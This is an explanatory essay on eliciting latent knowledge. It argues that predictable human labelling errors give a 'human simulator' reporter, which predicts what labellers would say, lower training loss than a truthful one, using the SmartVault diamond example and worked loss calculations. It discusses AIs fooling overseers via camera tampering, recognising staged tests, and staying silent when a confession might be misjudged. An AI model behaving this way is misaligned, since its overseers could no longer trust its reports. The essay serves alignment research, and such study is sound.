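# How predictable errors in human labels favour an AI that predicts human answers over one that reports the truth

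## The setting: a model that knows more than the people who label its answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot check. To teach an AI to answer questions, trainers commonly have people answer many of them, treat those answers (called labels) as correct, and adjust the AI until its own answers match. This could produce an AI that reports the truth or one that predicts what people would say. If people's mistakes follow a pattern, the AI that predicts their answers will match the labels better than the truthful one.

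Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making powerful AI systems safe.

### The vault and the predictor

The example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. It has a huge number of sensors and actuators (the machinery that acts on the room), which can stop even very sophisticated robberies when used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the machinery, so an AI does it.

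The AI searches for actions that lead to good outcomes. It uses a predictor, a model that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the search picks the actions whose predicted video scores well. A person can follow some of these action sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, and the owner can judge those only by the video.

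A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera produces a video that looks good. The AI can arrive at such a plan without any ill will, because it searches for plans whose videos look good, whether or not the diamond is still there. The owner could install more cameras to monitor one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail against clever enough plans and it leaves the owner adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

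They look to the predictor instead. Suppose a robber is about to tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show. To get this right, its computation must take the tampering into account, so the predictor already contains the information the owner wants.

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a model to know something. Their informal tests include whether some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and whether that feature improves the model's predictions. They consider only questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. There is some evidence that present-day language models have knowledge that does not reliably appear in their output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which still uses the 2021 report's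 framing of the problem, cites findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be right, and that researchers can recover truth-related information from a model's internal activity without direct supervision.

### The reporter and its training

To get at the information, the trainers attach a second output, the reporter, to the predictor. In simplified terms, the predictor has two stages. The first infers what is happening, and the second turns the result into video. The reporter takes the predictor's internal state from the first stage and a question in ordinary language, and returns an answer. If the answer is that the diamond is gone, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

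The reporter also needs training, but people cannot reliably label plans they cannot follow, so the trainers use easy cases. They let a weak AI run the vault, because a person can understand its actions and its attempts at tampering are obvious. People watch the videos and answer questions, and training pushes the reporter's answers towards theirs. The trainers hope that a reporter that is right in the easy cases will also be right in the hard ones.

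This hope is plausible because the predictor already understands the scene, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano had described the same scheme in an earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He had the impression from years of conversations that a large fraction of optimistic machine-learning researchers expected some strategy to make capable models generalise in this way. He worried that predicting how a human would answer is also a natural thing for a model to learn.

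### Two reporters with the same training record

To say exactly what each kind of reporter computes, Christiano and colleagues imagine that both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, called nodes, in which arrows mark which variables depend on which others, and probabilities specify how strongly. Inference means fixing the nodes that correspond to the evidence and calculating probabilities for the rest. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier, but they use the Bayes net as a test case because a training method meant to work whatever the predictor looks like inside must also work when the predictor is a Bayes net.

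The two nets need not resemble each other. A person's net might have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a node for each point in space, recording what is at that point.

The truthful reporter, which the ELK report calls the direct translator, takes what the predictor has worked out about events and converts it into the person's terms. Here it would search the points in space for the diamond, set the person's location node to match, and read off the answer. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, identifies learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

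The human simulator takes much less from the predictor. It uses the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted rest of the video, which is exactly the evidence a human labeller sees. It runs the labeller's own inference on this evidence and outputs what the labeller would conclude. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has inferred about the room.

The table gives both reporters' answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

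| What happens in the room | What the camera shows | Truthful reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber hacks the camera, then carries it off | Diamond | No | Yes |

The first and third cases come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of the 197 entries to a contest for solutions. The camera images are identical in those two cases, so the human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

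The same review gives an example in which the human simulator's answer changes abruptly. A robber hides the theft by putting up a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and that time halves with each new attempt. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen rises entirely between two frames. The truthful reporter gives almost the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened, while the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes".

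*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a "human simulator" is defined by the structure of its computation, not by any desire to please its audience, as the name might suggest. It does its own reasoning from the raw evidence, roughly as a person would, and never uses the part of the system that has the answer. Other reporters could also do their own reasoning, in ways that are not quite human, and still get every easy question right.

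The truthful reporter can also give false answers, because it passes on what the predictor has worked out, and the predictor can be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if the system itself considers it the most probable. Its example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but false. In these terms, the truthful reporter is honest but not always truthful. The paper proves that the best guesses of a sufficiently capable system with enough information are always correct, so its honest answers are also truthful.

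### Training loss

The training loss measures how badly a model's answers fit the labels, so lower is better. The simplest version counts the answers that disagree with the labels. If a reporter disagrees with the labels on 30 of 1,000 questions, its loss is 30, or 3%.

A bare count is too coarse to steer a neural network. It treats a narrow miss and a confident blunder alike, and it usually does not move at all when the model improves slightly. Training therefore commonly uses log loss, also called cross-entropy, for which the model must state a probability. For a yes-or-no question, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, a documentation page of a Python library for machine learning, gives the formula

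L(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and p is the probability the model gave to "yes". One of the two terms is always zero. What remains is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the actual label 90% pays about 0.105. At 50% it pays 0.693, at 10% it pays 2.303, and at 1% it pays 4.605. A model that was certain of the opposite pays an infinite penalty. The training program averages these penalties over all the labelled questions and changes the model's internal numbers, a small step at a time, in whichever direction lowers the average. This procedure is gradient descent.

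The formula uses whatever labels the trainers supply as y, although the documentation calls y the "ground truth". In the vault example, y is what a person said after watching a video, so the formula does not include the truth about the diamond.

### The tie when labellers never err

Suppose the labellers make no mistakes on the training cases, so whenever a person says the diamond is there, it is. Then the human simulator and the truthful reporter give the same answer to every training question. They can also state the same confidence, because the trainers chose cases in which people are sure. Their losses are therefore equal, whether we count errors or use log loss, and would remain equal even with a million more examples of the same sort.

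Friedl and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Their own example is an AI that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Every label in training is right, but the AI later meets code with failures too subtle for the engineer to spot. The training data don't determine whether it will then report what is correct or what the engineer would have said. The proof compares a goal that rewards true answers with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The same behaviour is best for both goals only while the evaluator makes no mistakes. A training method that selects models only by how well they do in training may therefore produce what they call an evaluation simulator, their more general name for the human simulator. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the result doesn't depend on any difficulty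 in translating points in space into the location of a diamond.

The theorem's conclusion is qualified by "may" and depends heavily on the training method being "indifferent". But actual training methods have an inductive bias, meaning that they tend to favour some models over others that fit the data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, because it favours some solutions but leaves all of them available. One way to create it is to add a penalty for complexity to the loss. Christiano and colleagues rely on a bias like this to rule out absurd reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana".

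It is much harder to say which of the two serious candidates a preference for simplicity would favour, because that depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the truthful reporter needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to the person's. When the two sets of concepts are close, the dictionary is short and the truthful reporter is simpler. If the predictor instead represents the room as atoms or fields, working out how many people are present may take a long chain of conversions, and the chain gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. The model of a person stays the same size, so for a large and alien enough predictor the human simulator is simpler. Christiano adds in his earlier post that an AI whose main task already involves predicting people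 has most of what it needs to simulate a human.

So with perfect labels, the outcome depends on inductive bias, which nobody has shown to reliably favour the truthful reporter. Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on that problem and largely set aside labelling mistakes. But real labellers make mistakes, and when those mistakes are predictable, the human simulator fits the labels better than the truthful reporter does.

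## The argument that predictable errors favour the human simulator

The argument has five premises:

1. A label records what a person said about a case, whether or not it was true.
2. Some of what people said in the training data is false.
3. Information available to the reporter makes those mistakes predictable, at least in part.
4. The models that training could produce include a reporter that predicts some of the mistakes and still matches the correct labels.
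5. Training favours models with a lower loss.

The first four premises imply that some available reporter has a strictly lower loss than the truthful one, because it matches every label that the truthful reporter matches, plus some of the false ones. The fifth premise means that training pushes towards the reporter with the lower loss.

In ten example cases from the vault, the trainers ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. In the last case, a robber swaps the diamond for a glass copy, and the person watching the video mistakes the copy for the real diamond. The predictor has tracked the swap because glass scatters light slightly differently, which changes the video it has to forecast.

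| Cases | What happens in the room | Label | Truthful reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7–9 | A robber carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| 10 | A robber swaps it for a glass copy | Yes | No | Yes |

The truthful reporter disagrees with one label in ten, so its loss is 10%, while the human simulator's loss is zero. Both match the labels in cases 1 to 9, and a thousand more cases like these would still leave the human simulator one label ahead. A patched reporter that tells the truth about everything except glass copies also matches all ten labels.

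### The strawberry and the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument before the ELK report. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, he uses the example of an AI that has to learn what it means for a strawberry to be on a pedestal. One person puts objects in front of the AI's webcam. Another watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry on the pedestal, and the button presses are the labels.

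Several steps lie between the strawberry and the label. The strawberry is on the pedestal, the second person sees it, she judges it to be a strawberry, and she presses the button. The trainers want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry being on the pedestal, but the labels record whether she pressed the button.

Suppose a few convincing plastic strawberries get in among the training objects and she presses the button for them. The concept "whatever makes her think it is a strawberry" fits those labels better than the concept "strawberry". Or suppose she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Her beliefs about strawberries don't explain that label, but the concept "anything that gets the button pressed" does, provided the AI takes account of the banana peel on the control-room floor.

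Yudkowsky concludes that, for an AI that understands the whole chain, the concept that best fits the labels is "whatever causes the button press". This concept accounts for the earlier steps, since a real strawberry is one of the things that get the button pressed, and also for later errors, which a concept closer to the strawberry can't account for. Experiments don't correct this, because if the AI makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether it counts, the person presses the button and the result favours the wrong concept.

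He saw some hope of solving the problem with the machine learning of the time. A training method might, for instance, look for a direct relation between the object and the button that does not involve a model of the person. He expected this to fail for a sufficiently advanced AI, which could describe the object by properties so complicated that they amount to a hidden model of the person's psychology. Christiano and colleagues point out that by the "best possible" classifier Yudkowsky may mean the one that predicts the labels in the most natural way, or the one that would do best if the trainers kept collecting data, rather than just the one with the lowest training loss.

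Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2022, in item 20 of "AGI Ruin", his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He describes the errors of human raters as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so that the best predictor of their answers includes the errors. The word "compactly" adds to the strawberry example the point that a model needs little capacity to represent a mistake that fits into a short rule, such as "people take good glass copies for diamonds".

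He also calls this a fact about the environment, not the optimiser. That is correct for the ranking by fit, because the human simulator matches more labels in the table above whichever method trains the model. But the training method also affects which reporter training produces.

### Christiano's version and its readers

Christiano reached the same conclusion in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021). He calls the human simulator the "instrumental" model and the truthful reporter the "intended" one. His example is a model that watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People supply the labels.

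He writes that the instrumental model is sure to fit these labels, while the intended model may fail to match them where people made mistakes. If the trainers collect data indefinitely, sometimes make mistakes and take no special steps to handle them, he expects training to produce the instrumental model, no matter how good the inductive bias is.

Christiano had proposed two ways of labelling. In the simple one a person just answers the question, and in the complex one the trainers draw on extra footage, several people and help from AI. A reader asked in the comments whether the two kinds of label had to be identical, or only equivalent in the judgement of the complex process. Christiano replied that they had to be exactly equal, because otherwise the instrumental model would do better than the intended one.

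In a comment on a follow-up post, a reader pointed out that the human simulator can have an advantage even when every label is true. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the label contains the wording that a person happened to choose. To predict that wording, a model needs a fairly good understanding of how people think. Christiano agreed that the intended model would need some clever change in the training to outperform the human simulator. In its appendix on data errors, the ELK report also counts any arbitrariness in human answers as an imperfection that favours the human simulator. So the argument does not require some answers to be false, although a more forgiving loss function can deal with differences in wording.

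In a later post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano leaves out human mistakes by modelling the labeller as an ideal reasoner who draws the correct probabilistic conclusions from the evidence. He grants that real people make errors, and hopes that the techniques from his earlier post would let a model learn the ideal person's answers instead.

### Can trainers get labels that are never wrong?

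Instead of relying on someone watching a video, the trainers could stage the robbery and take the label from their own script. A participant in a 2026 online discussion proposed something similar for AI systems that cheat on tasks. Trainers would build tasks with a subtle way to cheat and reward the model for admitting to cheating, which they could check because they had planted the opportunity. In the vault example, this would correct the label in case 10 if the trainers had staged that robbery.

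Christiano considers schemes of this type in his 2021 post. He thinks they face a difficulty because the model learns whatever process actually produces the labels, and the trainers cannot add examples in which that process goes wrong. Staging gives correct labels only for tricks the trainers know about. Another participant in the 2026 discussion doubted that honesty learned in staged cases would carry over to real ones, partly because a capable model might recognise the staging.

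Some readers of the 2021 post questioned whether labels can be false. One argued that people set the questions and judge the answers, so any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer. Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. But he replied that everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated, and that imitating them in those cases is clearly different from answering honestly. His example was a model that reports that no one entered a data centre, when an intruder had got in and altered the surveillance logs.

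The reader answered that "no one" might reasonably mean "no unauthorised person". Another reader brought up questions like "Is this good art?", which a model can answer only if it knows whose answer is wanted. For these, predicting the person's answer may be the same as being right. These examples limit the argument to questions with factual answers, but those include the location of a diamond.

Careful people might still be able to label easy cases without a single mistake. Christiano and colleagues discuss trainers who want a billion labels with no errors. They consider an error rate of one in a billion potentially achievable with realistic care and paranoia. Even at that rate, a billion independent labels would contain one error on average, and the chance of none would be about 37%. A 99% chance of none would require a rate of about one in 100 billion. These rates include every kind of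 error, however, and not all errors help the human simulator.

### Can a reporter foresee the mistakes?

Yudkowsky's banana peel example is a good test of the premise that mistakes are predictable. If the AI can observe the control-room floor and people slip there regularly, the peel helps it predict the labels. If it sees only the pedestal, a mistaken "yes" for a scarf is a random error.

A large enough network could still lower its training loss by memorising that the label for this particular scarf is "yes". But it would have to memorise each such error separately, and doing so would not help it predict the next batch of labels, whereas a rule about glass copies lowers the loss every time one appears.

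The argument also requires the reporter to know better than the labeller. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano imagines a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses a hidden one. If the model hasn't detected that chair either, its honest answer matches the wrong label, so training doesn't penalise it. Christiano worries only about errors that the model can identify. He adds that the model must understand why the person went wrong, because otherwise the instrumental model would not predict the label either.

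A reporter could learn how people misjudge what they see from either the predictor or the labels. The vault's predictor learns to forecast video of a room, which doesn't obviously teach it about human error, but a capable predictor may already contain a model of people. Christiano and colleagues consider it almost inevitable that the reporter will reuse this model if trainers train the predictor and reporter together. Even without any theory of human eyesight, a reporter that trains on many labelled videos of glass copies can learn that people say "yes" to them.

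Arbital has a more worrying version of the same doubt. An AI may understand strawberries during development but understand the person at the button only later, when it is more capable. The premise would then become true only after the trainers had tested the system, so tests on the weaker system would not reveal the problem.

Worst-case analysis requires only that a suitable reporter be possible. One participant in an ELK discussion pictured training as drawing reporters at random from a giant barrel, throwing back each one that makes an error in training and keeping the first that makes none. If the labels were perfect, this procedure could yield either a truthful reporter or a human simulator, but with the ten labels in the table it would reject the truthful reporter at case 10. Gradient descent is less strict and doesn't search at random.

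### Why correct labels do not cancel the false ones

That difference leaves room to object to the last premise. Training lowers the loss, but it need not find the lowest loss available. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes the same tie when the labels are flawless. Alexander also writes that if the training examples include thieves who fool the observers, the AI will "definitely" learn to convince people that the diamond is safe. The five premises establish only that another reporter has a lower loss. Whether training produces that reporter also depends on the inductive bias and the number of false labels.

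The point came up in 2026 in discussions of OpenAI's work on confessions, which Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar of OpenAI explain in a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026). After doing a task, the model produces a second output, the confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps its reward for the task and can earn more by admitting the cheating. Barak and his colleagues expect this training to produce maximally honest confessions. But the judge that scores the confession can make mistakes, as a labeller can.

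One participant was not very worried about mistakes of this kind. People who rate AI answers for a living complain of incomplete instructions, minimal training and unrealistic time limits, yet the language models trained on their ratings do well on many tasks. The participant argued that this stage of training mostly strengthens or weakens patterns of behaviour that a model has already picked up from text. If one pattern is to protect the diamond and another is to fool the owner, some rewards will go to the wrong one, but this does no lasting harm as long as the protective pattern gets more reward overall.

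Another participant replied that this confuses noise with bias. Noise occasionally pushes the model in the wrong direction, but enough correct labels outweigh it. However, every label that rewards the truth also rewards the human simulator, and some labels reward only the simulator. The participant compared this to relationship advice on a web forum. Good advice might earn a reward 80% of the time, but an exact imitation of what the forum's users would write earns it every time. On this view, the model will learn to tell the truth only if truth-telling starts out with more weight.

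In the table of ten cases, cases 1 to 9 reward both reporters equally, so adding more cases like them would not offset case 10. The earlier participant's example is different, because a model that protects the diamond and a model that fools the owner may well get different rewards in many ordinary cases. Good labels in those cases favour the model that protects the diamond, but they cannot favour a truthful reporter over one that predicts the labels perfectly.

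### A simulator has to guess how it is judged

In the next reply, a participant questioned whether the prediction would be perfect. A human simulator must know how people evaluate the case. In the vault, it must work out which camera the labeller is watching, how closely, and whether she has seen a glass copy before. It can be wrong about any of these, but the truthful reporter doesn't need to know them. So trainers could use a range of situations in which the AI lacks exact knowledge of the evaluation. People would then only have to avoid being so clueless and predictable that the AI does better by guessing the setup and simulating them than by reporting the truth. The participant suspected that part of the ELK problem comes from examples that give the AI perfect knowledge of the setup.

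This objection is serious, as a simple example shows. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are false. A truthful reporter whose answers are all correct disagrees with those 20. A human simulator predicts 15 of the 20 mistakes, but because it has wrong ideas about the labellers, it also expects mistakes they don't make, and so mispredicts 3% of the 980 correct labels, or about 29. With the 5 mistakes it failed to predict, that makes about 34 disagreements, so the truthful reporter matches the labels better.

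In general, let e be the share of labels that are false, f the share of those that the simulator foresees, and g the share of correct labels that it mispredicts. The truthful reporter's loss is e. The simulator's loss is e(1 − f) + g(1 − e), so the simulator does better only if

ef > g(1 − e).

In the example, g would have to be below about 1.5%. If only one label in 1,000 is false, g has to be below about 0.1%, even if the simulator is certain to foresee the false label. The more accurate the labels are, the more precisely a simulator has to know the labellers for guessing their answers to score better than reporting the truth.

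However, the calculation assumes a simulator that guesses in every case and ignores the predictor's information about the room. Other reporters can use that information and depart from the truth only where a mistake is likely. Suppose that ten of the cases involve glass copies, and that labellers miss eight and catch two. A truthful reporter disagrees with eight of these labels. A patched reporter that answers "yes" for glass copies and truthfully everywhere else disagrees with two. The patch relies only on the fact that glass copies usually fool people, so it doesn't need information about which camera the labeller used.

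When we count errors, such a reporter scores better than the truthful one whenever it can pick out a kind of case in which labellers are wrong more than half the time. Under log loss it can score better even when they are wrong less often than that, because it can shift its stated probability towards the label that people often give. Uncertainty about the judging can therefore stop the full human simulator from beating the truthful reporter, but some other available reporter will still beat it unless the uncertainty leaves no recognisable kind of mistake.

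A member of OpenAI's confessions team made a related argument for honesty. If a model could perfectly predict what it can get away with saying, it might learn to say that. But if it sometimes predicts wrongly, confessing is safer, because it can give the judge the evidence, and the judge will then very probably believe it.

Another participant answered with hypothetical numbers. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering on its own, but a 5% chance of failing to understand the model's explanation and marking an honest confession as inaccurate. Then silence fails once in 1,000 cases and confession fails 50 times, so if both failures carry the same penalty, saying nothing scores best. A truthful reporter can answer without guessing how people will judge it, but its score still depends on their judgement, as in case 10, where the labeller marks a correct "no" as wrong.

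Training makes labelling errors easier for a reporter to predict, because each label corrects its guesses about how people label, and a large data set provides many corrections. Trainers can make this learning less useful. For real systems, Christiano and colleagues recommend using different people who might make different mistakes. They also recommend training some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that it is unclear what the human evaluators are capable of. Differences between labellers make individual lapses harder to predict, but they help less with mistakes that nearly everyone makes, such as being fooled by a good enough glass copy.

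### Why the ELK report sets label errors aside

Christiano and colleagues state in their main text that if the human ever makes a mistake, the learning process would favour the human simulator. They leave this problem to an appendix, "Avoiding data errors", where they grant that a tie between the two reporters requires, in some sense, zero systematic error. They give four reasons for working first on the case where the reporters tie.

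They think there are many plausible ways to reduce the training set's error rate to zero. They therefore accept that errors matter, and they rely on methods that trainers would still have to make work. To catch the remaining errors, people or their AI assistants would also have to notice that a confident judgement might be wrong.

Their second reason is that even perfect labels don't break the tie, so the training method probably has to change. Until it does, nobody knows what kind of data it will need or what it would mean for that data to be perfect. This is a good reason not to treat clean labels as the whole solution, but it doesn't weaken the case against labels with errors.

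Their third reason is that a method which reliably learned the truthful reporter from perfect labels would probably still learn it from slightly imperfect ones. That seems right, since an inductive bias strong enough to settle a tie should outweigh a very small difference in loss. It also explains how they can say in the main text that a single mistake favours the human simulator, yet expect in the appendix that the truthful reporter would survive a few. The loss favours the simulator from the first copied mistake, but training may still produce the truthful reporter. However, nobody had found such a method when they wrote, and they don't estimate how much error it could tolerate.

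The last reason is that it is easier to begin by asking how to learn the right reporter from flawless data. Christiano and colleagues similarly describe their disagreement with Yudkowsky as being about which part of the problem is most productive to tackle first. They think the wrong inductive bias is more likely to be the fundamental obstacle, and that it is very hard to predict whether the need for perfect data will block progress until someone knows how large the margin of error can be.

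## Which errors count, and how much loss they cost a truthful reporter

The margin of error needed depends on how much more loss the labellers' mistakes add for a truthful reporter than for a human simulator. That difference depends on both the number of mistakes and how well the features of a case predict whether its label is false. If 1% of labels are false, the simulator may have a sizeable advantage or none at all, depending on how predictable the false labels are.

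### Predictable and unpredictable mistakes

JCGM, the international committee that defines the vocabulary of measurement, calls an error systematic if it stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random if it varies unpredictably. If a kitchen scale reads 20 grams too high on average, and its readings vary unpredictably by a gram or two, the 20 grams is systematic error and the variation is random error.

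Labels are categories, not quantities, so the definition needs some adapting. The entry for *systematic examination error* in IUPAC's international glossary of chemistry gives an example in which the right answer is B. One round of 29 examinations gives B eight times, C nine times, D eight times and E four times. Another round gives B 16 times, C nine times and E four times. C and E are the systematic errors because they appear in both rounds.

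These definitions concern repeated examinations of the same thing. A reporter in training mostly gets new cases, so a mistake matters here only if something the reporter can observe about the case helps to predict it. The trainers need not know about the pattern. JCGM notes that the cause of a systematic error can be unknown, and that people can correct for an error they know about. The mistakes that favour a human simulator are those the reporter can predict and the trainers haven't corrected.

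*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces labelling errors to the case being labelled, lasting tendencies of the labeller, and temporary circumstances such as tiredness. Its example of a difficult case is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. A labeller without medical knowledge might consistently reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. A tired labeller might accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then reject the same claim an hour later. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three sources of error in a dataset for which several people had judged how the two sentences in each pair relate.

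A reporter that sees only the sentence can learn that labellers make more mistakes on ambiguous sentences. To predict the mistake about vitamin D, it also needs some information about who is labelling. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) models this by giving each labeller a separate pattern of errors. So a mistake that is random for one reporter can be systematic for another that observes more, as in Arbital's example of the slip on a banana peel.

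Asking more people removes only some mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, models a human as a source of random answers, with a probability for each possible answer to a question. Sampling enough answers averages out the randomness. But if most people give a false answer to some question, more samples only make that answer look more certain.

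Many mistakes are partly predictable, in that people get some kinds of case wrong more often than others, though not every time. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of label noise, the technical term for wrong labels. Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability. In class-conditional noise the probability depends on the true answer, and in instance-dependent noise it also depends on the individual case. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most existing methods dealt with noise that doesn't depend on the individual case, because instance-dependent noise is complex to model. Yet human labels probably contain a lot of instance-dependent noise. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, expect human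 labellers to make more errors on intrinsically harder cases.

Class-conditional noise can bias labels without helping a human simulator. Suppose labellers miss one theft in 50, whatever the theft looks like, and never report a theft that did not happen. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) attributes noise of this type to "systematic confusion between classes". But once the true answer is known, no other feature of the case helps to predict the label. A truthful reporter can therefore fit these labels as well as any other reporter by reporting each theft with 98% confidence.

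This works only while most labels are right for each true answer. Friedl and colleagues describe a wind gauge that has jammed and always shows no wind. If trainers took their labels from this gauge, a model that had accurate information about the weather would fit the labels best by answering "no wind" in a gale. Menon and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the error rates for the two true answers add up to less than 100%, so labels always contain some information about the truth.

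### The advantage under log loss

Let X be everything about the case that could help to predict the label, including what happened in the room, what the camera shows, and any clue to who is labelling. Let T be the true answer and Y the label. Anyone who knows X also knows T, because X includes what happened in the room.

This section compares a truthful reporter, which predicts the label from T alone, with a reporter that uses all of X. The truthful reporter may hedge by answering "yes, 99%" instead of a flat "yes". However, it must hedge by the same amount whenever the true answer is the same, because otherwise it would be using more than T.

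For convenience, we measure the loss in bits by taking the logarithms in the scikit-learn formula to base 2. A reporter that gave the actual label 50% then has a loss of one bit instead of 0.693, and one that gave it 25% has a loss of two bits.

Take all cases with the same true answer t, and let p(y|t) be the share of them with the label y. If a reporter gives label y the probability q(y) in each of these cases, its average loss is

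Σ p(y|t) log₂ [1/q(y)] = Σ p(y|t) log₂ [1/p(y|t)] + Σ p(y|t) log₂ [p(y|t)/q(y)]

where Σ means adding up over the possible labels. The first sum to the right of the equals sign is the entropy of the labels. It is zero if the label is always the same, and one bit if "yes" and "no" are equally common. The reporter can't change it. The last sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of stating the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. So the reporter does best by stating how often each label actually occurs. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, use a more general version of this split, which also holds for squared error.

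Averaging the entropy over the true answers gives H(Y|T), the conditional entropy of Y given T. This is the lowest loss that a reporter can reach if it knows only the true answer. The same argument with X in place of T gives H(Y|X), the lowest loss for a reporter that knows the whole case. The loss advantage is the difference:

H(Y|T) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X|T)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between label and case, given the true answer. It measures how much the rest of the case helps someone who already knows the true answer predict the label. It is zero if the labels have the same frequencies in all cases with the same true answer, and positive otherwise.

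The equation assumes that the case X determines the true answer T. If it didn't, knowing T might also improve the prediction of Y, and the advantage would be I(Y;X|T) − I(Y;T|X). *From Association to Decision Value* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for robots, uses the same derivation to measure how much knowing the goal helps to predict a demonstrator's actions. It adds that the result is not a theorem about optimisation or about what a finite model learns. In practice, a human simulator would get only part of the advantage, because it has to learn the labellers' habits from limited data.

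### Three examples with 1% false labels

The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Every question is yes-or-no, 1% of the labels are false, and false labels are equally common whether the true answer is yes or no.

A truthful reporter that hedges optimally gives the true answer 99%. Each correct label then costs it log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, and each false label costs it log₂(100), or about 6.64 bits. Its average loss is

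H(Y|T) = 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.081 bits per label.

This figure is the same wherever the false labels fall, because the truthful reporter uses only T. But where they fall does affect how well a reporter can do if it uses the whole case.

Suppose the errors are fully predictable, so that people always say "yes" to a glass copy, always say "no" when the diamond is there but the camera angle is odd, and make no other mistakes. A reporter that has learned this pattern can predict every label with certainty, so H(Y|X) is zero and its advantage over a truthful reporter is the full 0.081 bits per label.

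Now suppose that all the mistakes occur in dimly lit videos, which make up 2% of the cases, and that people get half of these wrong. The best any reporter can do on these videos is to give each answer 50%, for a loss of one bit. In the other 98% of cases the label is certain and the loss is zero. H(Y|X) is therefore 0.02 bits, and the advantage is 0.081 − 0.020, or about 0.061 bits. The reporter that predicts human answers can't predict which dim videos people got wrong, but it keeps three quarters of the advantage because it can predict that people were right about all the others.

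The uncertainty about dim videos might come from having two labellers, one who always gets them wrong and one who never does. If some feature of the case shows who is labelling, the errors become fully predictable and the advantage rises back to 0.081 bits. If trainers hid the labeller's identity, the truthful reporter's loss would be 0.020 bits per label lower.

If the errors are random, nothing in the case helps to predict them. The best any reporter can do is assign 99% probability to the true answer, as the truthful reporter already does, so predicting human answers gives no advantage.

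These figures are for a truthful reporter that hedges by the right amount. If it is overconfident and assigns the true answer a probability of 99.99%, its loss on each false label is 13.3 bits, and its average loss rises to about 0.133 bits per label. When the errors are fully predictable, its average loss exceeds the human simulator's by that whole amount. When they are random, its average loss is still 0.052 bits higher than the best possible reporter's.

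However, a truthful reporter can avoid those 0.052 bits of loss without simulating anyone. It only has to learn how often labels agree with the truth. When the predictor gives a probability of almost 100% that the diamond is safe, an answer of 99% is slightly too low, but the owner can still infer the truth from it because the reporter makes the same adjustment everywhere.

### Counting wrong answers instead

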